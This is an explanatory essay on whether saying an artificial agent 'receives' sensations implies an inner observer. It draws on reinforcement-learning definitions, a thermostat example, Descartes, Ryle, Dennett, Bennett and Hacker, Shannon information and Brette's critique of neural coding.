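# The homunculus problem in describing how an artificial agent receives sensations

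## What it means to say that an agent receives sensations

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes inputs from its surroundings and produces actions that affect them. Robot vacuum cleaners, programs that trade shares, and language models that can run commands on a computer are all agents. People who describe such systems nearly always write that the agent "receives" sensations, observations, percepts or rewards. The word is convenient and usually harmless, but it can suggest that there is an observer inside the machine who receives the sensations.

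Philosophers call an observer inside an agent a homunculus, from the Latin for "little man". The homunculus fallacy is explaining a system's capacity by attributing the same capacity to one of its parts. For example, someone might explain how a robot sees by saying that a component inside it looks at the camera image. The component's looking still needs an explanation, and explaining it the same way would require another observer inside the component. Whether "the agent receives an observation" commits this fallacy depends on what "receives" means, and people easily confuse several meanings of the word.

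### The agent-environment loop

The standard diagram has one box for the agent and another for the environment, which is everything outside the line that someone has drawn around the agent. An arrow for observations runs from the environment to the agent, and an arrow for actions runs back. At each time step t, the agent's rule for what to do takes in an observation, oₜ, and produces an action, aₜ. The action may change the environment, and then the next observation follows.

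*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal mathematical version. It starts with an interface, which consists of a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. An agent is a function that maps each history to a probability distribution over actions. An environment is a function that maps each history, together with the latest action, to a probability distribution over observations. A policy is the rule that maps an agent's history or internal state to its actions, and Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for self-evolving agents, has almost the same definitions.

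A history gets longer at every step, and real machines have limited memory. In the lecture slides for their textbook, *Agent architectures and hierarchical control* (2023), Poole and Mackworth point out that an agent has access only to the part of its history that it has remembered. So a working agent needs an internal state, s, which is whatever inside it carries the effect of earlier observations forward. Two rules then do all the work. One computes the next internal state and the other computes the action, both from the present state and the new observation:

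sₜ₊₁ = remember(sₜ, oₜ)

aₜ = command(sₜ, oₜ)

Their example is a program that buys potato chips for a household. Its observations are the price and the number in stock, and its internal state is a single number, a running estimate of the average price. If the price is below 90 percent of that average and the stock is below 60, the program buys 48. Otherwise, it buys 12 if the stock is below 12 and nothing if it isn't. With each observation, the program moves the stored average one-twentieth of the way towards the latest price. Saying that this program "receives" the price means that the price appears in those formulas.

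The notation is less settled than the picture. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) uses s for the environment's state, which the agent in general cannot observe, and a separate symbol for the agent's own state. Many papers do the same, so it is worth checking whose state an s stands for.

### A thermostat with one bit of memory

The problem arises even for an agent much simpler than the chip buyer, such as a thermostat whose sensor outputs 1 for cold and 0 for warm. The thermostat has one bit of memory, which holds the previous reading. It turns on the heater only after two cold readings in a row, so a single gust from an open door doesn't start the heater.

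In the notation above, o is the sensor's bit, s is the stored bit, and a is 1 for heater on and 0 for heater off. The remember rule replaces the old reading with the new one, so the next s equals the present o. The command rule sets a to 1 when s and o are both 1, and to 0 otherwise. At one reading a minute, a ninety-day winter produces a history of 129,600 readings, but the thermostat stores only one earlier reading at a time.

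*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) includes a worked example of a very small agent. The environment has one hidden bit, the sensor gives a noisy readout of it, and the controller has three memory states. One of the two available actions resets the hidden bit to a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it unchanged. At each step the agent "emits" an action, the environment "emits" an observation, and the controller "updates" its memory from the old memory and the observation. This description is complete without mentioning anyone who receives the observation.

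### Who receives what

Most authors use the verb "receive", but they disagree about what does the receiving. *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, divides an agent into a body and a controller. Stimuli such as light, sound, keystrokes and physical bumps reach the body, where sensors convert them into percepts, the textbook's term for observations. The controller receives the percepts and sends back commands, which actuators such as motors convert into actions. The verb therefore applies twice, first to the agent, which receives stimuli, and then to the controller, which receives percepts.

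A camera shows how much can happen between a stimulus and a percept. Light enters the lens, and the camera converts it into an array of intensity values. That array could be the percept, but more often the percept is the result of further processing, such as lines and edges, or the positions of bright orange dots. Some actions bypass the controller, as with a robot's stop button or a human reflex. When someone presses the button and the robot halts, the agent has received a stimulus, although its controller need not have received anything.

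The wording around "receive" varies more than the diagram does. Sensors "convert" stimuli in the textbook but "interpret" them in the slides. In the first edition's *Agent Systems*, the agent receives stimuli, while in the second edition's chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, agents receive information. The first edition also describes the controller as "the brain of the agent". These differences don't alter the mathematics, but interpreting normally requires understanding, whereas a strip of metal can convert a temperature into a voltage. A student who has just learned that the controller is the brain may well imagine it inside the agent, reading the percepts. The textbook's account of *Hierarchical Control* stacks several controllers, each of which "sees" the layers below it as a virtual body that supplies its percepts, so the receiver can be placed further inward with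 each layer.

In *Consciousness* (2005), a paper about what robotics can contribute to the theory of conscious experience, Kuipers treats the robot's body as part of the environment and only the computational process as the agent. The agent receives a sense vector, z, which lists all the current sensor values, and determines a motor vector, u, which goes out to the body. The robot's physical state, x, changes according to the physics of the world and the body, ẋ = F(x, u), and the sensor values depend on that state, z = G(x). From time to time the agent uses its internal symbolic state and the current z to select a control law, H. This law sets the motor output from moment to moment, u = H(z), until some condition ends its run and the agent selects another.

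If one follows Poole and Mackworth, a flash of light on a camera lens is a stimulus that the agent has received. Kuipers instead places the flash in the environment, so the agent receives something only when the camera's numbers reach the computation. Both boundaries are workable, and there are reasons for choosing either, but one must be chosen before we can say what the agent received.

A software agent may have no lens. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) allow such an agent's percepts to be just encoded strings of bits. Today's tool-using agents are close to that. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents on tasks such as travel booking and accounting, the environment returns an observation for each tool call, and "The agent sees only what the tools return". Here "sees" describes which information the agent can access, since the environment also stores hidden test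 cases and answers that never enter the agent's history. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) uses more psychological language and gives the agent a "mental state", with modules for memory, goals and a model of the world. In the equations, though, the mental state is a variable that a learning rule updates after each exchange, and it has the same role as s.

### Three meanings of "receive"

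To receive something, in the physical sense, is to be changed by it. A beach receives sunlight and gets warmer. The metal strip in a thermostat receives a draught of cold air and bends. Sensors receive stimuli in this sense, since a stimulus, strictly speaking, is a physical event that changes the state of a sensor.

In the mathematical sense, to receive something is to have it as an input. The square-root function receives 9 and returns 3. Kuipers's agent receives z in this sense, and a controller receives a percept in the same sense. A physical change in a device is not always an input to it. For example, sunlight warms the thermostat's plastic case, but the warmth of the case does not appear in the rules for s and a.

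The symmetry between agents and environments is a reason to think that the mathematical meaning involves no observer. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) note in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that, under their definitions, swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Ahilan's wording has the same symmetry, since the agent receives an observation from the environment and the environment "receives" an action from the agent. If having an input required an observer in the agent, it would also require one in the environment, but nobody concludes that a living room notices when the heater comes on.

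An agent can have an input that makes no difference to what it does. The 2023 definition by Abel, Precup and colleagues permits an interface with just one possible observation, so that the same symbol arrives at every step. The 2025 paper requires at least two possible observations, but the agent's output can still be the same whichever one arrives. The paper therefore defines plasticity, a measure of how far an agent's observations shape what it does. A thermostat with a cut sensor wire would have no plasticity. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, which is the environment's capacity to influence the agent's actions. Requiring an agent to respond to its input, rather than just have one, still doesn't add an observer to the account.

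The remaining meaning is noticing, as when a person who receives bad news becomes aware of it. In humans, noticing often but not always accompanies the physical change and the input. Kuipers cites change blindness, in which people fail to notice startlingly large changes in a scene because they are concentrating on something else or because their view is briefly interrupted. Light from the changed scene still reaches their eyes and affects the receptors there.

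Kuipers also gives a vivid picture of an observer inside the agent. A pair of colour cameras alone generates over 440 megabits of data per second, and Kuipers calls the whole sensor stream "the firehose of experience". To convey its size, he adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person in a closed room answers Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding any Chinese. In Kuipers's version, a torrent of sensory information rushes in through one wall and out through another, while "John", inside, examines the stream and records fragments of it.

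Taken literally, John would be a homunculus, because he can already examine things. But the theory doesn't depend on him. Its equations contain "trackers", functions that take the sensor stream as input and output a symbolic description, for example by keeping a pointer on the part of the image where a person is walking. Kuipers claims that a robot with enough of this machinery would be conscious. This claim is bold and open to dispute, but it rests on the trackers and how they connect sensing, memory and action, rather than on John.

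The physical and mathematical meanings of "receives" are harmless, but confusing either with noticing leads to a bad argument. For example, someone might argue that a thermostat receives a signal that the room is cold, that whatever receives a signal must be aware of it, and that something in the thermostat is therefore aware of the cold. The first premise is true if "receives" means having an input, but the second is plausible only if "receives" already means noticing. No single meaning makes both premises believable, so the conclusion does not follow. An artificial agent might still notice things, but the claim that it does needs better evidence than the fact that it has an input.

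People rarely state the argument this plainly, and it is usually implied by their choice of example. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward), explains that an agent learns its model of the world from "all the sensation that you receive". He describes the part of the agent that constructs its internal state as "your sense of where you are now". He also says that his standing example of an AI agent is a person. His theory needs only a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and rules for learning from it. But when the example is a person, it is natural to assume that someone notices the sensations, and easy to carry that assumption over to a machine without arguing for it.

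People are less tempted to imagine a homunculus in the thermostat, so it is a good case for asking where a sensation is received. Suppose the sensor gives its second 1 in a row and the heater comes on. The metal strip bent in the cold, but it would have bent the same way outside the thermostat. The wire only carried a 1 from the sensor. When the heater came on, the memory bit held the reading from a minute earlier. The cold affected the heater through the part that compares the two bits, but that part's only inputs were two 1s. This leaves the question of whether one of these parts receives the cold, the whole device does, or there is no place where it is received.

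## The inner observer and the infinite regress

In the thermostat, it is tempting to choose the part that compares the two bits as the receiver of sensations, since both bits arrive there. We can choose it without committing the homunculus fallacy, because a part can compare two bits without being aware of either. Philosophers have mostly discussed the fallacy in relation to human vision, where it is easy to imagine someone inside the head watching a screen.

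### The argument step by step

Suppose Maria sees a cup, and someone explains this by saying that there is a picture of the cup in her brain. Critics of such explanations argue that three premises lead to an unwelcome conclusion:

1. A person sees an object by having a picture of it inside the head.
2. An inner picture produces seeing only if something inside the head sees the picture.
3. Whatever sees the inner picture does so in the same way, by having a picture of its own inside it.
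4. Therefore, every act of seeing depends on a further act of seeing, and the explanation never finishes.

Maria's picture of the cup needs an observer, who needs a picture of that picture, which needs another observer. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* quotes an interview in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a little man watching a screen inside the head. If the little man has full human vision, his head must contain another screen and another viewer, and the series never ends.

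The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who finds it absurd has to reject at least one of them. The argument doesn't show which one to reject, and its best-known proponents have rejected different ones.

### Which premise to reject

Premise 1, that people see by having inner pictures, is a stronger claim than that such pictures exist. An image does form at the back of the eye. In *Optics* (1637), Descartes describes seeing one in a dead animal's eye after replacing the membrane there with a white surface. He also thought that the picture passes into the brain and still somewhat resembles the object there. The dispute is about whether having the picture explains how people see.

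The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that an inner copy of the world does not explain seeing. In *Behaviorism at fifty*, a reprint of a 1963 essay, Skinner (1984) attacks what he elsewhere calls the "copy theory" of perception, the view that people know the world through copies of it inside the body. He imagines someone coating the visual area at the back of a person's brain with photographic emulsion and developing a reasonable copy of whatever that person was looking at. Many people would regard this as a triumph for the physiology of vision, but Skinner thought it would be a disaster, because we would have to start again and ask how the person sees the picture in the brain, with less of the brain left in which to look for an answer. He proposes that seeing is a form of action by the organism rather than a form of reproduction.

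Replacing the picture with something less like a picture doesn't by itself stop the regress. A robot's percept might be a short list of the positions of orange dots. If something in the robot has to read that list as a person would, the regress starts again. Skinner makes the same point about theories in which the brain reconstructs the outside world from scrambled signals, since someone would then have to see the reconstruction.

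A defender of inner representations has most reason to reject premise 2, that an inner picture works only if something sees it. A state inside a system can also work by causing other changes. In a robot that follows an orange ball, the camera produces an array of numbers, a program computes the ball's position from the array, and the position sets the speed of the wheels, all without anything looking at the array. The premise seems plausible because an ordinary picture, such as a painting, informs only those who see it.

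Descartes rejected premise 2 as well. He warned against supposing that the picture causes perception by its resemblance to the object, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain". In his view, the movements that make up the picture act directly on the soul to cause sensations. Part of his evidence was that people struck in the eye seem to see sparks, even in the dark. The blow sets the fibres of the optic nerve moving as a bright light would, although it looks nothing like a light.

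This removes the inner eyes but keeps the inner perceiver. Later in the same discourse, Descartes writes that "it is the soul which sees, and not the eye". He also says that we can judge an object's distance by viewing it from two positions, through a mental act that involves reasoning much like a surveyor's. The soul doesn't need to look at a picture, so there is no regress of pictures. But it can already sense and reason, and his only account of how brain movements give it sensations is that nature has ordained them to do so. Rejecting premise 2 therefore removes the regress but doesn't explain perception. An engineer can explain the robot's perception by describing its program, but Descartes had no equivalent explanation for the soul.

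According to Premise 3, the inner observer needs an inner picture of its own. One could reject this by saying that the observer sees the first picture directly. But if direct seeing is possible, Maria could have seen the cup directly, and there was no reason to put a picture in her head.

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, deals with a version of this reply. He argues against the sense datum theory, which holds that, strictly speaking, people see private, momentary things such as patches of colour. On this theory, glimpsing a horse race consists in observing a patchwork of colours. Ryle objects that observing anything involves having at least one sensation. If having a sensation is a kind of observing, then observing the patchwork requires another sensation, which requires observing something else, "and so on for ever". He compares the mistake to noticing that clothes consist of stitches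 and concluding that each stitch is a very small garment.

A defender of the theory could answer that people observe their sense data without having any further sensations. Ryle replies that such a person would be an "angelic and impassive contemplator" of sounds and colours, who could come across tickles without being tickled. The theory was supposed to explain what it is to have sensations, but this defence explains it in terms of someone who has none. Ryle's reply seems right to me, but only against an inner observer with full powers of observation. It does not rule out an inner part that does something much simpler.

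 Fred Attneave and Dennett both defend inner parts of that simpler kind, and their defence amounts to rejecting premise 3.

### Why circularity is worse than infinite length

An explanation of seeing that relies on an inner seer never ends, because each seer needs another inside it to explain how it sees. A separate fault, less famous but more serious, is that the explanation assumes what it was supposed to explain.

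The series of little men does not explain how any of them sees, and this would be true even if the series could exist. An infinite series is not always a problem. Every whole number has a successor, for example, and this causes no trouble in arithmetic. The little men do raise practical difficulties, since infinitely many of them would have to fit in one skull and finish their work before Maria could see the cup. But they could do both if each man were half the size of the one before and worked twice as fast. If the first took 100 milliseconds, the second 50 and the third 25, the whole series would take only 200 milliseconds.

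Someone could also end the series by declaring that the fifth man sees without a picture. This finite explanation is no better than the infinite one, because the fifth man's seeing is as mysterious as Maria's was. Stopping at the first man would leave the same problem, so the explanation fails as soon as it introduces him, even if no others follow.

*The Homunculus problem*, a page from Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, illustrates infinite regress with a set of Russian dolls that never reaches a last doll, and circularity with a cake recipe that lists cake as an ingredient. The page treats both as illustrations of the same problem, but the recipe would be useless even without a regress, because it requires the cake it is supposed to produce.

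Circularity is a fault in an explanation, but a mechanism that contains a smaller copy of itself might still work. Yogurt, for instance, is usually made by adding a spoonful of yogurt to milk. This method works, but it doesn't explain how milk first became yogurt.

For an artificial agent, then, we should check what the first inner part can already do. "The robot recognises the ball because its vision module recognises the ball" is circular if that is the whole explanation. But if an engineer can explain how the module finds orange regions, measures their outlines and compares them with a circle, the word "recognises" is only a label for those steps.

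### A place where everything comes together

People who reject an immaterial soul can still imagine a central spot in the brain that does the soul's job. Principia Cybernetica Web compares this spot to an air traffic controller, who watches incoming planes on a radar screen and sends instructions to the pilots. In this picture, the mind is a control centre for the body, and the controller inside it also needs a mind.

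Dennett called this picture the Cartesian theater in his book *Consciousness Explained* (1991). In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne describe it as a place in the brain where "it all comes together" and the results of the different senses are presented for judgement. They doubt that anyone openly believes in such a place, but think that the image still influences theorists who would reject it. In their alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, the brain's discriminations are spread out in space and time, and there is no final presentation to an audience.

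The image is natural because it works well for whole people. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that a conscious mind is an observer, with a point of view that moves through the world. If Maria watches someone hammering on the far side of a field, she sees each blow before she hears it, because the light reaches her first. We can settle the order by asking when the light and the sound each reached her. It is a mistake to ask the same question about signals inside her head, as though there were a smaller Maria for them to reach.

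Schwitzgebel, in *Dennett on Cartesian Theater* (2007), finds Dennett's criticism odd. Dennett attacks the claim that a person has a conscious experience if, and only if, something reaches one particular spot in the brain. But his argument is mainly that there isn't always a fact about exactly when an experience happens, on a scale of tenths of a second. From this he seems to conclude that there are in general no definite facts about the flow of experience, a much more radical claim that the argument about timing does little to support.

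The objection is useful because a central place and an inner spectator are different things, and the regress argument counts only against the spectator. In the thermostat, both bits come together in one part, but that part doesn't see anything. A brain might have a region on which all conscious experience depends, and this would lead to a regress only if someone explained the experience by saying that the region watches what arrives.

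Principia Cybernetica overlooks this difference when it infers that the mind must be spread over a network, with no single part where everything meets. It argues that any part that makes decisions would have to perceive what happens outside it, and so would need "a seat in the theater". But such a part needs only inputs. The regress argument doesn't show whether human decisions depend on one region or many, which is a question for neuroscience.

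Ryle has another image that fits artificial agents rather well. A prisoner has lived since birth in a windowless cell, and only flickers of light on the walls and tappings through the stones reach him from outside. Somehow he learns from these about football matches and flower gardens. Ryle rejects this as a model of perception because people observe robins and football matches, not their own sensations.

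A robot's controller is not in the prisoner's position, even though its only inputs are numbers from the sensors. The prisoner sees the flickers and hears the tappings before he begins to interpret them, while the controller computes with its numbers without first perceiving them. If anything observes the ball, the best candidate is the whole robot, which turns its camera and follows the ball around the room.

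### Bennett and Hacker's different charge

The philosopher Anthony Kenny introduced the name "homunculus fallacy" in a 1971 paper, and he meant something broader than the regress. He started from Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see, hear or be conscious. Kenny objected to the "reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects", such as brains and electrical systems. Predicates are descriptive expressions such as "sees" or "is angry". Putting a little man in the head was only the most naive form of the mistake.

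The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed part of this complaint into what they call the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they define it as ascribing to a part an attribute that makes sense only for the whole. They argue that a person sees, thinks and decides but the person's brain does not, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines don't.

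This charge is independent of the regress, since an explanation can have either fault without the other. Saying that an engine flies is a mistake about parts and wholes, but it doesn't lead to an endless series of smaller engines. In the sense datum theory, the whole person observes the patches of colour, and Ryle still finds a regress.

Dennett replies, as quoted by Bennett and Hacker, that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions". He agrees that no part has beliefs in the full sense, but he thinks that part of a brain can believe in a weaker sense that a nearby door is open, much as a young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she quite knows what a doctor is. He stretches the words this way to help scientists break a complicated ability into simpler ones.

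Bennett and Hacker answer that the child's behaviour justifies applying the word "believe" to her. She says that Daddy is a doctor and points to his office. If she sees the cat run under the sofa, she toddles over and looks for it. No part of a brain can do any of these things. They add that calling a brain's processes sorts of believing makes about as much sense as calling the brain a "sort of ocean" because both are grey, have wrinkled surfaces and contain currents.

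The joke doesn't answer Dennett's point, because he relies on similarities in what the parts do, and a grey, wrinkled surface doesn't help explain how anyone finds a door. Bennett and Hacker are more convincing when they discuss particular explanations. Saying that the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, "sort of remembers" for a short while tells us nothing about how people remember. It uses a stretched word in place of an explanation, which is the circularity problem again. Each use of such a word has to be checked for this problem, and a general ban would also exclude the cases in which someone has explained what the part does.

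The two sides also disagree about maps. When a person looks at something, the pattern of activity in part of the visual cortex preserves some of the layout of the scene. Dennett thinks that the brain uses such patterns as maps, and that experiments should settle whether they work as images. Bennett and Hacker say that a map needs a reader who knows its conventions, and that brains have no eyes to read with. This is premise 2 applied to maps instead of pictures. Many robot vacuum cleaners store a grid of the floor, and a planning program uses it to choose a route around the furniture. The grid helps to explain why the robot doesn't hit the sofa, even if it isn't literally a map.

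Some philosophers also doubt that the fallacy concerns parts and wholes. John Searle objected that a brain is part of a person's body rather than part of the person. Bennett and Hacker reply that the brain is certainly part of the human being. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) raises the same doubt as Searle and restates the criticism in terms of family resemblances between uses of a word.

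Bennett and Hacker object to applying psychological words to a whole artificial agent as well as to its parts. They hold that a computer doesn't literally remember or calculate, any more than a filing cabinet or a slide rule does. Applying such words to the whole robot instead of its controller would therefore avoid the mereological fallacy but wouldn't satisfy them. Their objection to the whole robot rests on a view about what these words mean, and the regress argument doesn't support it.

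### What the regress argument leaves standing

Skinner went further than the regress argument allows. He wrote that when we dream of wolves, no wolves are there, and that it is harder to understand that "not even representations of wolves are there". The argument does show that an inner film and an inner audience cannot explain a dream. But earlier encounters with wolves, or with pictures of them, could have left a state in the sleeper's brain that leads the sleeper to talk about wolves after waking, without anyone having to watch it. Skinner also rejected representations because a theory with only tendencies to behave is simpler. That is a reasonable consideration, though experiments could outweigh it.

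We can often inspect the inner workings of an artificial agent directly. The potato chip program stores a running average of the price, and engineers know where the number is, how each new price changes it and how it affects the next order. The average represents past prices in the modest sense that it depends on them and guides the program's response to them.

Inner monitoring does not cause a regress either. A robot might have one program that estimates the position of a ball and another that measures how much the estimate jumps from one camera frame to the next. When the jumps get too large, the second program slows the wheels. It responds to the state of the first program using only subtraction and a threshold. A regress would begin only if someone claimed that the robot is aware of its uncertainty because the monitor is aware of it, without explaining how the monitor is aware.

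Bennett and Hacker would still question the word "information" in descriptions of such systems. They accept that people can derive information from features of a brain, as they can from tree rings, but deny that a brain contains information the way a book does. A book has readers, but it is less obvious who or what could read a number in a robot's memory.

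## Signals, information and the question of who reads them

Engineers would say that the number in the robot's memory contains information about the ball, and would call the voltage from its camera a signal. Neuroscientists say that cells in the eye encode the brightness of a light. In everyday life, a signal is meant for somebody, and a code is useless unless someone can decode it. These words can therefore imply an inner observer in a description that never mentions one. "Information" also has a technical meaning that involves no observer, but it is much weaker than the everyday one, and people easily shift between the two.

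### What Shannon information measures

The technical meaning comes from the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. It concerns how two variables vary together. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y. The sum runs over all pairs of values and gives the mutual information in bits. If the variables are independent, the fraction equals 1 for every pair, so its logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0.

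Suppose the thermostat's room is cold at half of all readings, and the sensor is right nine times out of ten whether the room is cold or warm. The mutual information between the room and the sensor's output is then about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect sensor. Now suppose an electrician wires the sensor backwards, so that it usually outputs 1 in a warm room and 0 in a cold one. The mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because the room's state can be inferred from the output as accurately as before. But the thermostat now usually heats the room when it is warm and leaves the heat off when it is cold.

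A scientist who knew about the mistake could still work out the state of the room from the wire. This doesn't help the thermostat, because its rule for the heater still treats 1 as cold. Mutual information measures how well someone who knows the probabilities could guess one variable from the other. It is symmetrical, so the room also carries 0.53 bits about the sensor. The formula has no term for who reads the signal or how it is used.

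In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, Müller (2007) borrows a joke from a paper by Peter Wallis. The Weather Rock hangs from a tree outside a club in St Kilda, Australia, and a sign explains that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if the rock is swinging, it is windy. The rock carries this information, but here too only the people looking at it can use it.

Müller asks how the rock differs from a thermometer, and one natural answer is that somebody made the thermometer to show the temperature. Words and other conventional symbols represent something for a person or a group of people. If everything inside an agent were such a symbol, the agent would need a person inside it to read them. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan avoid this by appealing to functions instead of readers. On their view, a state in a frog's brain represents a fly if the state's biological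 function is to help the frog survive by catching flies. It is hard to say whether this function makes the state represent a fly or any small dark speck, but the account doesn't need anyone in the frog to read the state.

### Brette's question: information for whom?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks that his own field regularly confuses what a scientist can learn from a brain with what the animal can. His article, Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, drew more than two dozen published commentaries. The part of his argument that concerns readers goes roughly like this:

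1. Scientists say that a neuron encodes a property when its activity varies with that property in an experiment.
2. Working back from the activity to the property requires knowing how the two correspond and what else the experimenter held fixed.
3. The experimenter knows these things, while the animal has only the activity.
4. So the experiment shows that the activity is informative to the experimenter, which leaves open whether it is informative to the animal.

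A cat's neuron might produce 20 spikes, or brief electrical pulses, when an experimenter shows the cat a bright vertical bar, and 5 when the bright bar is horizontal. The experimenter can tell the bars apart by counting spikes. But a dim vertical bar might also produce 5 spikes, and so might a picture of a mouse, so the count identifies the bar only for someone who knows that every stimulus was a bright bar. In a blog post on the neural "code", Brette concludes that the experimenter, not other neurons, reads it. Brette points out elsewhere that an organism could never tell from the activity alone whether something else had caused it.

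Saying that the brain decodes its activity does not explain how that activity comes to stand for something if the decoder must already know what it stands for. Such a decoder is an inner observer whose own knowledge needs explaining, so the regress begins again.

The argument counts against inferring an animal's knowledge from an experimenter's success, but it doesn't show that an animal must know what activity corresponds to before the activity can help it. Nothing in a correctly wired thermostat knows that 1 means cold, yet the 1 helps turn on the heater because an engineer connected it that way. Evolution or learning could likewise set up useful connections in an animal.

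In *Neural coding*, his reply to the commentaries, Brette (2019) describes the stretch reflex. When a muscle stretches, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. We can explain how this loop resists stretching without looking for a code in the sensory neuron or a subtraction in the motor neuron. But Brette doesn't reject representation altogether. A cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and turn its eyes towards the source after the sound has gone, so something in the cat must maintain the effect of the click.

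### Replies to Brette

Some commentators thought the word "code", which Brette attacked, was harmless. Schultz and Gava proposed that the neural code is just the set of rules that neurons obey. But they denied that the cells that set the heart's rhythm encode running speed, although these cells fire faster when a person runs. Brette replied that their broad definition gives no reason to exclude the heart. The natural reason would be that heart cells have the wrong function, which is a claim about how their activity is used as well as what it correlates with.

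De-Wit and colleagues agreed that scientists talk too much about what they can decode, and suggested asking what the brain could decode instead. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Opening the black box within the black box*, they had already argued that many brain-imaging results would need a different interpretation if researchers took Shannon's definition seriously. Brette objects that decoding normally means recovering the original message, and that a brain doesn't turn its activity back into the angle of a bar. This is a fair complaint about the word, but the proposal still works if "decode" just means that later parts of the brain respond differently to different patterns.

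Gallistel's reply draws on animals that navigate by the sun, which have to allow for its movement across the sky. He concludes that their brains must subtract the sun's present direction from the desired course, and so must encode both angles. Brette answers that this evidence comes entirely from behaviour, which shows only that the animals act as if they were subtracting.

Each side is partly right. If an animal keeps its course as the sun moves, something in its brain must depend on the sun's direction or on something that varies with that direction, such as the time of day. But many mechanisms could produce the same headings, so we can't conclude from the behaviour that one group of neurons stands for each angle and another takes the difference.

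Brette gives an example of how the search for a code can go wrong. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mostly by comparing their loudness at the two ears. Researchers found neurons in the lateral superior olive, a structure in the brainstem, whose firing rate rose or fell steadily with the difference in loudness. For decades the accepted view was that these neurons encoded the difference for the rest of the brain. In 2018 Franken, Joris and Smith reported that earlier experimenters had mistakenly recorded from local neurons, which don't connect to other areas. The experimenters had missed the cells that do, which fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side.

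Huetz and colleagues point out that electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve makes people hear things. Brette replies that nobody doubts that neural activity has effects, and that the dispute is about whether a chain of messages is the right model of those effects. He calls this model bureaucratic. One official fills in a form about the angle of an edge and passes it on, another reads it and fills in a form about a face, and reading a form never changes it. Real neurons, by contrast, influence one another in loops and at particular moments.

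Barack and Jaegle answered that simple links between pairs of parts can add up to a circular system. Brette responded with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two of them would turn together, but all three jam, and studying them in pairs would not reveal this. The example shows that a list of what each neuron encodes would be an incomplete explanation. It doesn't show that such a list would be useless, since we would still need to know which gears touch to explain why they jam.

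### Shannon's receiver and the missing observer

Shannon's theory included a diagram of a communication system in which a source produces a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and the signal crosses a channel, where noise may corrupt it. A receiver then turns the signal back into a message for its destination. The independent researcher Lance Nizami claims that neuroscientists who borrow this scheme presuppose an observer. Nizami's *Homunculus strides again* directs this argument at calculations of the "information transmitted" by neurons, a quantity that textbooks later renamed mutual information.

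In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami (2017) restates the argument that Shannon's system has a receiving side that mirrors the transmitting side, whereas a laboratory animal's brain has nothing that converts spikes back into the original message. The neuroscientists do the converting themselves, and according to Nizami, they are standing in for little beings in the animal's brain who would have to examine the spikes.

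Nizami is probably right that most of the brain does not work like a telephone line, but the inference from this to little beings in the brain is weaker. A neuroscientist can calculate the mutual information between a sound and a train of spikes from their joint probabilities alone, without supposing that anything in the animal does the same. The homunculus problem arises when the neuroscientist adds that the spikes tell the brain about the sound, which suggests that something in the brain reads them.

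Even a real decoder doesn't have to be an observer. Many robots compress their camera images and send them by radio to another computer, which decodes them back into arrays of numbers. This setup has every element of Shannon's diagram, and its receiver is a short program that engineers understand completely. Shannon allowed a message's destination to be a thing rather than a person.

### The designer, the observer and the robot

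Roboticists run into the same confusion because they often build an agent and then watch it. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier discuss it as the frame-of-reference problem in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their 1999 textbook *Understanding Intelligence*. The problem is to keep track of how the designer, observer, agent and environment are related, so that a description from one point of view isn't mistaken for a claim about another.

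Their simplest case is a lawn-mowing robot. Its designer has given it the task of keeping the grass short, but nothing inside the robot needs to represent this task. They say animals don't have tasks at all. An observer who says that ants have the task of carrying food to the nest is summarising the effect of what the ants do.

Observers also divide behaviour into pieces. If a friend gets up in a cafeteria and leaves for class, we might describe this as going to class, as avoiding a chair and heading for the exit, or as moving the left leg and then the right. Pfeifer and Scheier call such divisions largely arbitrary and warn against assuming that each piece has its own module inside the friend. Likewise, seeing a rat run along a wall doesn't show that it has an internal representation of wall following. A robot with a touch sensor on its right side will follow a wall on that side using two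 rules that don't refer to walls: turn slightly left when the sensor is pressed, and slightly right when it isn't.

The chapter uses the "Fungus Eater", a robot the psychologist Masanao Toda imagined in 1961, which collects uranium ore on a distant planet and lives on a local fungus. It is too far away for remote control and has to rely on its own sensors, including an ore detector such as a Geiger counter. Its designers on Earth would naturally say that a high count informs the robot of uranium. If the count came from a leaking reactor in an old spacecraft, the designers could discover the mistake from a photograph of the site. The robot would have the same number in its memory either way, and would start digging unless input from another sensor stopped it.

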